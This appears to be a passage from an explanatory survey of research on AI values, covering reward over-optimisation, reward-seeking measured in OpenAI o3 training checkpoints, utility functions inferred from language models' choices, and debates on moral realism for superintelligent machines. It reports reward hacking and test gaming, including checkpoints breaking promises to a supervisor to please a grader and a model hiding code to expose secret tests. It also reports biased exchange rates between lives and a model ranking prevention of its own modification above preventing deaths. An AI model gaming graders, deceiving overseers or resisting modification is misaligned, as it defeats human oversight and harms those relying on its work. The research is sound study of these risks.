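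Activity inside the models was a better predictor of how training on one value affects another. To find a model's internal pattern for a value such as honesty, researchers can give it honest and dishonest responses to the same prompts and record the average difference in its activity. Two values count as similar if their patterns point in similar directions. The best method based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness.

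A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the spill-over unexplained. Still, the contrast with 0.05 matters to developers because they describe the values they want in words. Training a model on one value can have little effect on another that sounds related, yet interfere with one that sounds unrelated. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate, and another in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour broadly.

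The internal patterns also helped predict how firmly models hold to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated those values, as if the model had written it. Models whose six values had similar internal patterns were more likely to return to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

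Liu and colleagues also compared the models by measuring, for each model and training method, how similar the internal patterns were for every pair of the 66 values. The average correlation between the results was 0.84. If one model's pattern for kindness is closer to its pattern for patience than to its pattern for thrift, the same is usually true of the others. The models come from two developers and differ in size, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run and suggests that the models share a structure of values.

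But this comparison included no data from people. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, so they can share its errors. Because people wrote that text, the models' shared structure probably resembles the human one to some extent. It could equally reflect what people write about values more than how they live by them, or habits common to this kind of network. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same similarities in people, for instance by testing whether someone who becomes more honest also tends to become fairer. *The Grounding Gap* found only a weak match between models' and people's associations with abstract words, which is a reason for caution.

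### Searching too hard for a high score

*Over-optimisation* means pushing up a reward model's score beyond the point where the true value still rises with it. The machine that compared all 1,000 plans and picked a terrible one was an extreme case. How much damage a few overrated plans do depends on how many plans the machine looks at. Suppose it draws plans at random from a large collection and picks the one with the highest score. The true worth of 99% of the plans is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model scores these correctly. The other 1% are worth 0 but score 12:

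| Plans drawn | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

With ten draws, the machine usually finds a good plan and has less than a 10% chance of drawing a terrible one. With 100 draws, that chance is 63%, and the machine picks a terrible plan whenever it draws one. The score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would think more searching was still helping.

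The problem is older than learned reward models. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that played a boat-racing game with a hand-written reward. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in learned reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder for a small model's scores, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, as in the last column of the table.

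Chatbot developers usually respond by limiting the search. During training, they subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's responses drift from those of the model they started with. This is like stopping at ten draws. It works if the original model was already fairly good, but it rules out any excellent responses that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

Another approach is to correct a reward function after a system trained on it has exposed its errors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that the harmful errors are overestimates, because a system searching for high-scoring plans will find a bad plan that is overrated but merely miss a good one that is underrated. In one of their examples, engineers reward self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars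 keep the motorway fast by blocking the slip roads. In their method, people compare the trained system's behaviour with that of an ordinary, safe system and say which they prefer. The reward function is then corrected, mainly by lowering the scores of the behaviour they reject.

In tests, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, because the comparisons come from wherever the search has led, where ordinary examples are scarcest. However, these experiments used simulated people whose answers came from the true reward function. Real raters may see only part of the outcome, and would then approve of an overrated plan that looked good to them.

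Real raters can also disagree with the people who hired them. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose between keeping straight, swerving left and swerving right in 200 imaginary car crashes. A rulebook defined the right action as the one that injured the fewest pedestrians. Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes, and a reward model learned from their picks. The program that learned mainly from this reward model followed the rulebook in only 42.5% of test cases, while always swerving left would have followed it in about half. In many of the other cases, the program sacrificed the car's occupants, which the raters had tended to prefer. Without the human feedback, the program followed the rulebook much more closely.

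Mbrice and colleagues take this to mean that such training captures ethics as people live it, but two raters are far too few to support that. The result does show that an outcome can be a failure by one standard and a success by another. The same picks could express what the raters cared about or only a flinch from the thought of steering into someone. In the first case, the program followed people's values at the expense of the intended objective, and in the second, it followed their mistake.

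### Siding with the grader

In the boat race and the table of plans, a system comes to make errors that happen to score well. A system could also work out what its scorer rewards and produce that. Developers train recent language models heavily on tasks such as programming, where an automated *grader* scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

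A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, graders reward double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model favors the grader's preference over the users' by 40 percentage points.

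Each detail of this design rules out an alternative explanation. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. If the documents had covered only the grader, a model might have started using double quotation marks because it assumed that users liked them too. An early version had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues tested the final method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

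They then applied it to *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training, from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against a made-up European law, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

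Quotation marks are harmless, but Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then discovers that it can't finish the task without the tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
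|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually did the opposite of what OpenAI's leadership wanted according to the documents it had read, even when those preferences were reversed. Without the other column, its 9% would look like excellent honesty. The same documents described both parties' wishes, so the checkpoint probably had information about what the leadership wanted but acted on something else.

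This comes close to the test for tracking, which needs cases where the training signal conflicts with what it was meant to represent. In these cases, the late checkpoint mostly followed the signal. But the leadership's wishes were fictional and not the same as what people care about. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their measure applies only to the kinds of task they tested, and that the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer.

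Finished models have shown signs of the same tendency. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Training a model to cheat also seems to increase its lean toward the grader in matters unrelated to cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this model's lean toward the grader in coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly.

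Developers can correct a CoinRun agent that has learned to run to the right by moving the coin, so that running to the right scores badly. They can't correct reward-seeking this way, because the grader decides the score, and no training task can make pleasing the grader score badly. If they notice a model breaking promises and add tasks that reward honesty, a well-meaning model will improve, but so will a reward-seeking model that has learned what graders now want. Only the well-meaning model can be expected to keep its promises when it believes nobody is grading.

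### How a trait spreads in training

Why would the late checkpoint lean toward its grader so much more than the early one? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an answer from population genetics. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above average. Suppose a trait, such as looking for clues about the grader, appears in a share π of attempts, and attempts with the trait score g higher on average than attempts without it. The log-odds of the trait, log(π/(1 − π)), then grow with each batch of training by about

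2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A trait needs an advantage, since nothing happens if g is 0, but it also needs to be common enough for training to find it. If it appears in 1% of attempts, π(1 − π) is about 0.01. At 10% it is 0.09, and at 50% it is 0.25. The same advantage therefore works about 25 times faster on a trait that half of the attempts show than on one that appears in 1%. A rare trait can stay nearly invisible for a long time and then spread quickly.

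The report found that a trait's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted how common it became more accurately than starting frequency alone. This qualifies a hopeful view, which the report attributes to recent industry work, that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviour is in place before reinforcement learning begins. A model starts from what it learned from human writing and human examples, but later training can change its behaviour considerably.

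*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose developers can run 10,000 attempts. If they use them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 chances. Working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all 10,000. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can therefore start out extremely rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

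*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

Even if the essay is right, varied training doesn't make reward-seeking inevitable, because doing what the developers meant also works wherever the grader is right. Variety favours both strategies over narrow tricks. Their scores differ only where the grader is wrong, and reward-seeking scores higher there. Even if graders misjudged just 2% of tasks, reward-seeking would have a small advantage, which could produce a large change over enough batches. It would lose that advantage if guessing at the grader's wishes caused the model to make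 mistakes on more than a few of the other tasks. More accurate graders should therefore slow the spread of reward-seeking, even though they can't penalise it directly.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is still thin. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short for the trait to spread, or its tasks may have given reward-seeking too little advantage. The o3 result may also depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's run, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints.

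## Utility functions measured in language models

Language models may rank outcomes in ways that nobody trained them to. Researchers have tried to measure such rankings by having models choose between outcomes thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind and concluded in *Utility Engineering* that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as models get larger.

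### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, requiring it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many versions of Llama and Qwen. Newer models have since superseded all 23.

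Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter each time. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" whether a car or $3,000 came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They therefore treated the repeated "A" as a sign of indifference.

They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their formula, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ:

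P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1, the model picks x 76% of the time when both spreads are 1 and 92% of the time when both are 0.5.

The fit would be poor if a model's choices often formed cycles, such as favouring the kayak over the car, the car over the money and the money over the kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately.

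Larger models also came closer to the expected utility rule. For instance, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of the two outcomes' utilities. This held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. When models answered freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

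Mazeika and colleagues also trained *linear probes* on the open models. These are simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processes the outcome's description. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

If a model is indifferent between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, its exchange rate between them is ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate in GPT-4o. They also found that it traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

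To calculate the rates, they measured the utility of saving various numbers of people, N, from each group X, and fitted a curve:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Suppose a is 1 for both countries, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, about the same as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. With spreads of 1, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time.

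But a much weaker preference can produce the same rate. If a is only 0.2 and the gap in b is 0.46, ten American lives still equal one Japanese life, although the model picks one Japanese life over one American life, or ten American lives over one, only 63% of the time. An exchange rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from low sensitivity to the number of lives. Both are faults, but the exchange rate alone doesn't show which one a model has.

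The curve often fitted the models' choices very closely. But it also implies that going from one person saved to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which few people would endorse.

### Coherence, influence and agreement

Mazeika and colleagues say that the models are doing more than repeating biases from their training data. They sampled each choice separately, so a model couldn't see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. If a model were repeating scattered opinions, they argue, those opinions should not fit together so well, carry over to gambles and free-form answers, or be readable from its internal activity.

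That is good evidence that the models learned something more general than a list of opinions, but it doesn't show that what they learned differs from what was in the data. Nearly everyone who wrote the training text would rather have a kayak than an asteroid strike, so a network that learned to predict those people would also give coherent answers. A ranking also doesn't have to go beyond its training data to be right, as the map of Manhattan showed.

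It is also unclear whose ranking the method measures. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, and obtained a utility function for each. The functions for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can produce very different rankings depending on the character it is playing. Without such an instruction, the method presumably measures the ranking of the assistant that the developers trained the model to play.

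A measured utility function may have three properties, none of which guarantees the others. It is *coherent* if one set of numbers fits the model's choices. It *influences behaviour* if it changes what the model does when nobody is asking for its preferences. It *agrees with what people care about* if it ranks outcomes the way people would based on their own concerns.

A model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would pass most of the tests for coherence. Its choices would never go in circles, a utility function would predict them perfectly, and a probe could probably find the length of the description in its internal activity. But it would also rather receive $10 than see global poverty fall by 10%, because the first takes fewer words to describe, and nobody endorses that ranking. Evidence about the other two properties therefore has to come from something other than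 these tests.

### Offering models what they prefer

If a model's ranking works like a set of desires, the model should try harder when success brings about something it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first measured each model's utilities for saving people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the rankings were coherent.

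The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without being told which version of the prompt had produced each.

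The researchers repeated the comparison with other changes to the prompt. The percentages leave out ties:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. A plain request for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could have done better. Large differences in utility had no more effect than small ones, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than no prize at all. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

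The last row of the table shows that the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences can affect their effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the result may reflect that training. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, although the harmful causes had an effect under the same pretence. Developers would probably welcome the main result, since an assistant should translate a letter equally well whoever benefits.

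Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The link to donation advice makes sense because advising someone where to donate is close to the original question of which outcome is better. A biased ranking of outcomes could therefore do harm through a model's advice even if it never motivated the model to work harder.

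Other studies also had mixed results. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an online report, found that rankings of models' values only sometimes predicted their behaviour on new questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared questionnaires with strategic games. Models gave substantial weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires, but the weights inferred from their moves in the games were lower. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have overestimated how considerate the models were.

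### Stated values and actual choices

Developers could also ask a model what it values. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked older models about general principles and then put them in concrete situations. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then asked for the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse. GPT-4.1's chance of following a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the concrete cases. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a model can consistently be willing to sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two.

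Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoided this problem by inferring values from decisions of a single kind. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of an illness. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to avoiding a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

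Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, making it the best choice.

Costs estimated in this way matched 61% to 82% of the decisions of four models, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The costs the models reported matched only 24% to 58%. The estimates did better partly because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match. Still, the models' reports predicted their decisions poorly. When the researchers specified costs in the prompt, the models often adopted them only partly or overshot.

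*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found a similar gap in the reasons models give. The models chose, for example, between drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. A simple formula that weighted these features predicted 80% of new choices. But the feature a model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their explanations were not arbitrary, but they were incomplete.

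### The same question in a school essay and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, different wording, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated computer code. The model's task gave it no reason to answer differently in any of these checks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

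The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But two rankings would also have an expected correlation of 0.96 if they agreed only on the order of five groups of ten outcomes and arranged the outcomes within each group at random. The rankings from Trhlik and colleagues' models mostly agreed within groups too, though 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

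The trade-offs changed more. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one death there below preventing an AI from being modified when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

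The models may have changed their preferences or only their guess about what the user wanted them to write, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to determine which. In the second case, the models would be like a columnist who takes a harder line in print than at home without changing what she cares about. Even then, an assistant almost always works on some task, so a utility function measured without one may be a poor description of the assistant people use.

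Inconsistencies also appear within a single task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models judged the content of investments much like textbook rational agents, but often valued identical portfolios differently when the portfolios' labels or positions changed.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of someone else's preferences. Suppose a model reads a traveller's description of what she likes and estimates that she would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $340 for an evening one. Those estimates imply that if both flights cost $300, the evening one would need a $60 discount for her to like them equally. If the model puts that discount at $20 when asked directly, no single utility function fits all its answers.

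All six models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed this sort of check. Even the best-fitting utility function left average errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In up to 12.5% of comparisons, the two ways of asking clearly implied opposite choices. Large models can fail this check and still rarely show cycles, because a model can rank options consistently without being consistent about how far apart they are. Ford and colleagues add that perfectly consistent answers still might not match what the traveller wants. They collected no human answers, so they couldn't test this or whether people would be more consistent.

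### Why larger models rank outcomes alike

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utility functions of different models become more similar as the models get more capable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses a similar method to infer how newer models, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3, rank people, companies and countries from the choices they make. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how similar the answers of 105 models are, the dashboard's rankings are almost identical across models.

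Part of the increase could be a side effect of measurement. Suppose two small models have the same underlying ranking, but random error accounts for half of the variation in each model's measured utilities. The correlation between the measurements will be only 0.5. Larger models answer more consistently, so the measured agreement between them would rise even if the underlying rankings never changed. But measurement error wouldn't explain why the underlying rankings are alike.

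Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data, because developers collect much of the same text from the web. Shared training methods could also be a cause, since their study used only chat models, which developers train in similar ways to be helpful and inoffensive. *The One-Word Census* cites evidence that this later training makes models' answers less varied.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of training data from those of training methods by comparing open models at successive stages of training. It concluded that models already tend toward the same few answers before assistant training, and that assistant training reveals and strengthens this tendency. Models trained on both common and deliberately implausible metaphors picked up only the patterns they already tended to produce. This favours shared data over shared methods as the explanation,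 but findings about metaphors may not apply to choices between lives.

A third possibility is that the models agree because they have all learned about the same thing, namely what people care about. Similarly, two networks trained on different taxi rides in Manhattan would agree about its streets because both had learned about the same streets. Shared data could also contribute to the agreement, since the rides would have much in common. The two explanations can be told apart where the data are misleading. If every taxi company's records contained the same nonexistent bridge, the networks would agree on the bridge too, and only the shared data would explain that agreement.

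If many models valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, their agreement would be a reason to suspect a common error, because hardly anyone would accept that rate on reflection. But models don't seem to share all their biases. When Trhlik and colleagues asked subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people, some models favored richer countries and others favored poorer ones. So models agree most on points such as saving lives being better than receiving money, which a model could learn from almost any large collection of human writing.

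Some researchers look for shared structure in models' internal activity, where Liu and colleagues found that several models organise values similarly. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports common structure even between networks trained on images and those trained on text, which is hard to explain by shared text alone. It acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. By its measure, untrained networks with random settings were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61), so much of the similarity comes from how engineers build the networks. Neither paper measured utilities, and networks that represent a dog's appearance similarly may still differ in how much they value its life.

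A better test would be to train each model on a different collection of text, where the collections disagree about some value, such as texts from societies with opposite views on arranged marriage. If shared data explain the agreement between models, their rankings should differ as the texts do. If the models still converged, something other than the data would have to be responsible, perhaps the training method or a common human concern behind both sets of opinions, though some people would see the convergence as a sign of moral truth.

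### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with better ones. Their proposed standard was a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss an issue and vote. They simulated the assembly using profiles of Americans from census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each person to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six of these citizens and cast their votes.

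They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes. If four of the six citizens chose A, training moved the model toward picking A two-thirds of the time. A penalty kept its internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before training. On questions not used in training, the model's agreement with the majority of simulated citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political preferences, which had been on the left and close to those of other models, also became less one-sided. In free answers, it named its highest-utility option slightly less often, with the rate falling from 36.6% to 30.0%.

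The experiment shows that ordinary training can change a model's measured ranking, and that the change extends to new questions. The target ranking was one language model's guess about how Americans would vote. Matching it reflects what Americans care about only as far as the guess is right, and the researchers did not check it against real voters. Six voters is also a very small sample. If 60% of the public favours an option, six people drawn at random will split evenly 28% of the time and vote against it 18% of the time.

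The simulation also left out the deliberation that makes an assembly attractive as a standard. Members of a real assembly hear evidence and argue before they vote, so the result should be closer to their idealised preferences. The simulated citizens voted separately, and the researchers instructed them to take their personal biases into account. The researchers also told the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, so the target partly reflected the researchers' own idea of a typical party member.

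Developers could train a model in the same way on the votes of a real assembly, which would be much better evidence of what its members care about. They would still have to decide whom to invite, since the model would have users in many countries. They would also have to check whether the model acted on its new ranking, because Zhou and Ackerman's models also had coherent rankings but worked no harder for the outcomes they ranked highest.

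## Moral facts as the standard

A real citizens' assembly could show exactly what its members care about and still vote for something wrong. The free adults of Virginia in 1800 would probably have voted to keep slavery, and a model that learned from their votes would have represented their attitudes accurately. If moral realism is true, those voters were mistaken about a moral fact that didn't depend on their attitudes, and the model would have copied the mistake. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find such mistakes and correct its values by itself.

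### What the hope depends on

In 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon defended something like this hope. They were answering a standard warning about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills everyone for the raw materials. They replied that such a machine is by definition far better than people in virtually every domain, including ethics, so it would surely realise that its plan was wrong and change its goal.

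Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that understanding ethics isn't enough to make a machine moral. A machine that cares only about winning at Go could work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and leaves the world with less pleasure. Neither fact would change what it does, because neither has anything to do with Go. For a machine to become moral by discovering moral facts, three claims must hold. There must be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, given that the earlier ones are true, would give the combination one chance in eight.

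Philosophers dispute all three claims, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) explains. Non-cognitivists deny that there are moral facts because they think "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, much as booing does, and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that people who say "stealing is wrong" mean to state a fact, but that there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that moral facts would be unlike anything else in our scientific picture of the world, because they would have to motivate people by themselves and people would need a special faculty to detect them. His point about the special faculty also counts against the claim that moral facts are knowable. Realists such as Richard Boyd reply that moral properties are natural properties, grounded in human psychology and social life, and that people can investigate them in ordinary ways.

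Externalists about motivation deny the last claim. They think someone can know that stealing is wrong and not care, as was probably true of the swindler who phoned pensioners. A machine might differ from the swindler if believing that something is good amounted to wanting it, but Lewis's theorem about desire and belief counts against the simplest version of that idea.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but he concedes that his argument is slightly circular. He had argued that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the same reason that Yudkowsky's machine would keep its goal of calculating digits of pi. This argument assumes that an intelligent machine can have and keep such a goal, which is false if the Tall Order is true.

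A machine that discovered morality might not be good for people either. Häggström cites a case from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the moral truth is that we should maximise pleasure, a moral machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure, so the machine would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure.

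### The belief pill

Another challenge to the claim that moral facts are knowable is the debunking argument. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true, so you are no longer justified in holding it.

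Natural selection may have worked like the pill. Ancestors who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and this would have happened whether or not parents really have a duty to their children. Joyce argues that people have a moral sense because it helped them cooperate. If so, we can explain our moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true.

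Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection's influence on our values poses a dilemma for moral realists. They can say that selection had nothing to do with the moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values it gave us were correct. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the moral truth. Street thinks this second option is bad science because there is a simpler explanation. Caring for children leads to more surviving children, and moral truth adds nothing to that account. By contrast, believing that there was a lion in the grass helped our ancestors survive only because there often was one.

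Some versions of the argument are narrower. Dale and Saad mention one by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Joshua Greene similarly argues that moral views based on strict duties have less justification than views that judge actions by their consequences. These conclusions favor the utilitarianism that Singer and Greene already held, which is a reason to check whether the beliefs they kept would pass the same test.

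### Choosing values for a machine

Suppose some developers accept an evolutionary debunking argument against all their moral beliefs. They can no longer make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine, so they might tell it to find the true moral theory and do whatever that theory recommends. But Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction over others is itself a moral judgement, so the debunking argument undermines it too.

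Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind, because rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs at once. Narrow arguments can still leave developers without an answer they need. For example, if evolution explains away our belief that humans matter more than other creatures, developers must still decide how the machine should weigh people against animals or other machines.

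Developers who aim only to satisfy people's preferences still face this issue. People may want their values to take account of the best available evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. If they do, a machine that ignored this evidence would not give them what they want.

The machine may also come across debunking arguments on its own and change its values in response. Dale and Saad imagine one that has learned to reject prejudice against animals, on the grounds that the prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty. It might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family, which has similar roots. Keeping the arguments from the machine is risky, because it might notice the gap and conclude that the missing arguments must be good. Dale and Saad would rather have machines that respond too little to such arguments than too much. A bad response could make a safe machine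 dangerous, and even a good one wouldn't fix a machine that was already dangerous.

One proposal is a parliament of AIs that differ in their moral outlook and can act only when most or all of them agree. In the illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Testers would show them invented evidence that humans believe early death is bad because of an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. A single vote against would prevent the killing. But the three copies have the same training, so whatever makes one of them accept a bad argument may affect all three.

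### Copies of human judgements

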